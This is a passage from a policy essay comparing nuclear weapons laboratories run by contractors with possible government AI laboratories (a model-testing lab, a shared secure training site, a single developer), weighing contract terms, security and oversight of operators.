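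Much of an operator's job is not research. GAO found that support work, such as security, buildings and grounds, generally made up about 25% to 50% of operators' costs in fiscal 2015. A nonprofit like Battelle knows how to do this work, and most AI companies do not. Battelle could run the site and hire an AI company as a subcontractor to train the models. Operators already rely heavily on subcontractors, and GAO found that subcontracts generally made up about 30% to 50% of their costs. However, the burst waste drum shows how an error can pass between a subcontractor and an operator.

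Replacing the operator would be harder than it was at Los Alamos. Most of the plutonium staff there stayed, partly because few other employers need their skills. AI researchers can easily move to a competitor, and jhallard notes that California companies cannot use non-compete agreements to stop them. The contract should at least forbid a parent company from moving key staff back to its own projects and require that the training code and data stay with the government. A university or nonprofit would be easier to replace because it has no rival AI business for the staff to join.

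Even then, the threat of replacement needs other bidders, and far fewer organisations can build a frontier model than can run a physics laboratory.

### Whether the nuclear comparison is useful

Some critics think nuclear history is the wrong place to look for ideas. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Only the President can order a nuclear strike, but the head of any AI company can release a model to the public, and the harm may come later, when other people misuse it. She cites two experts who think nuclear weapons have no equivalent to such a release. She accepts, however, that the comparison draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

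Her argument is a strong objection to copying the controls on nuclear weapons, because warheads are never available for millions of strangers to experiment with. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the related objection that AI is a general-purpose technology. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, adds that private finance drives AI. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A crash would be a real worry if the government took over the leading AI companies now.

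The best reply comes from Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are very different. It can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI before anyone tries it. Old proposals can also make people more willing to consider ambitious new ones, but this is a weaker defence because an ambitious proposal can still be bad.

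The case for studying the laboratories depends even less on AI being like a bomb. The government has used the same kind of contract far outside nuclear work, and an agency that cannot judge its contractor's work has a problem whether the contractor handles plutonium or computer code. Gibbons is right about the product, but much of what went wrong at Los Alamos was a failure of supervision. Supervising contractors is also a domestic problem, and LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international agreements.

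### A laboratory that tests models

A testing laboratory would fit the arrangement best. If the Federation's full version cost as much as the Software Engineering Institute, its budget would be only about 2.5% of Los Alamos's. The laboratory would not need to own a frontier data center or compete with the industry for every top researcher. A nonprofit or university could run it without a serious conflict of interest.

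A contractor-operated AI laboratory would still be affected by the government's shortage of experts. If nobody at the sponsoring agency could tell a good test from a bad one, the agency would have to trust whatever the operator reported, as NNSA trusted its contractors at Y-12. The agency could reserve part of the budget for federal specialists and for repeat tests at a second laboratory. Congress could also give the AI laboratory's director the same freedom to report unwelcome results that the weapons laboratory directors have.

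The operator would also have a less obvious conflict of interest. It would need AI companies to hand over their models, so it might avoid embarrassing them. Barring the operator and its parent organizations from taking the companies' money would help, but only a law could make the companies cooperate. The same law could require the operator to report every dangerous result, which would also help protect employees who exposed an unreported one.

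### A secure site for several companies

In this design, the government would own the site, and perhaps the computers, while several companies trained their own models there. An independent operator would run the buildings and security. Because the companies would keep their staff and weights, this design is the easiest way for the government to work with frontier developers without buying them. The companies could also pay rent, so Congress would not have to fund everything.

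The biggest danger is confusion about who is responsible for security, which contributed to the Y-12 break-in and could be much worse with several AI companies sharing a site. The agency should make the site operator responsible for all security, including the shared networks, and let it cut off any company that breaks the rules. Each company's lease should include the same list of security orders. Federal inspectors should also check the site, because the operator might not want to report a failure that would drive away its tenants.

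Sharing a site with rivals also creates risks. An employee of one company might steal another's model weights, and a hacker who got into one company's systems might reach the rest. Separate networks would reduce both risks but make the site more expensive. The operator would need to divide scarce computing time fairly, so it should not build frontier models itself or belong to a company that does. The agency could publish the criteria for allocating computing time and let companies appeal to a federal official.

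Owning the site would not give the government control of the models, and a company could move its best work elsewhere if it found the rules too slow. The agency could require companies to follow safety rules in order to use the site's power and computers, but this would work only if companies wanted to use the site.

### A single contractor-run developer

A single laboratory that built the country's most capable models would give the government the most control, but it would have almost every weakness of the weapons laboratories. The pressure to produce could be worse than at the plutonium building, because a competitor might release a better model at any time. If the laboratory's budget were as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project's was, it would be nearly five times NNSA's. The agency overseeing the laboratory would need far more people who could judge the work, and NNSA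 is already struggling to hire enough.

Los Alamos already has some of the needed terms, such as checks before certain operations start and one-year extensions, though NNSA granted Triad all its extra years at once. Others would have to be new. The operator should lose a large share of its whole fee for hiding a dangerous result, however good its models are. A fee of 1% of a $122 billion budget would be about $1.2 billion, enough for the penalty to matter.

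Terms like these would do much less to address the lack of alternatives. Livermore's scientists can challenge findings from Los Alamos, but a single AI developer would have no comparable organization to check its work. The agency could pay for a second developer, but it would have to split its computers between the two and lose some of the benefit of pooling them.

The private companies would be another difficulty. If they kept building frontier models, the laboratory would have to compete with businesses that spend several times as much. If the government closed or absorbed them, it could drive away the researchers it needed, and failures of supervision would matter more because the whole country would depend on one operator. Better contract terms cannot remove that dependence, so the single-developer design needs a much stronger justification than the other two.
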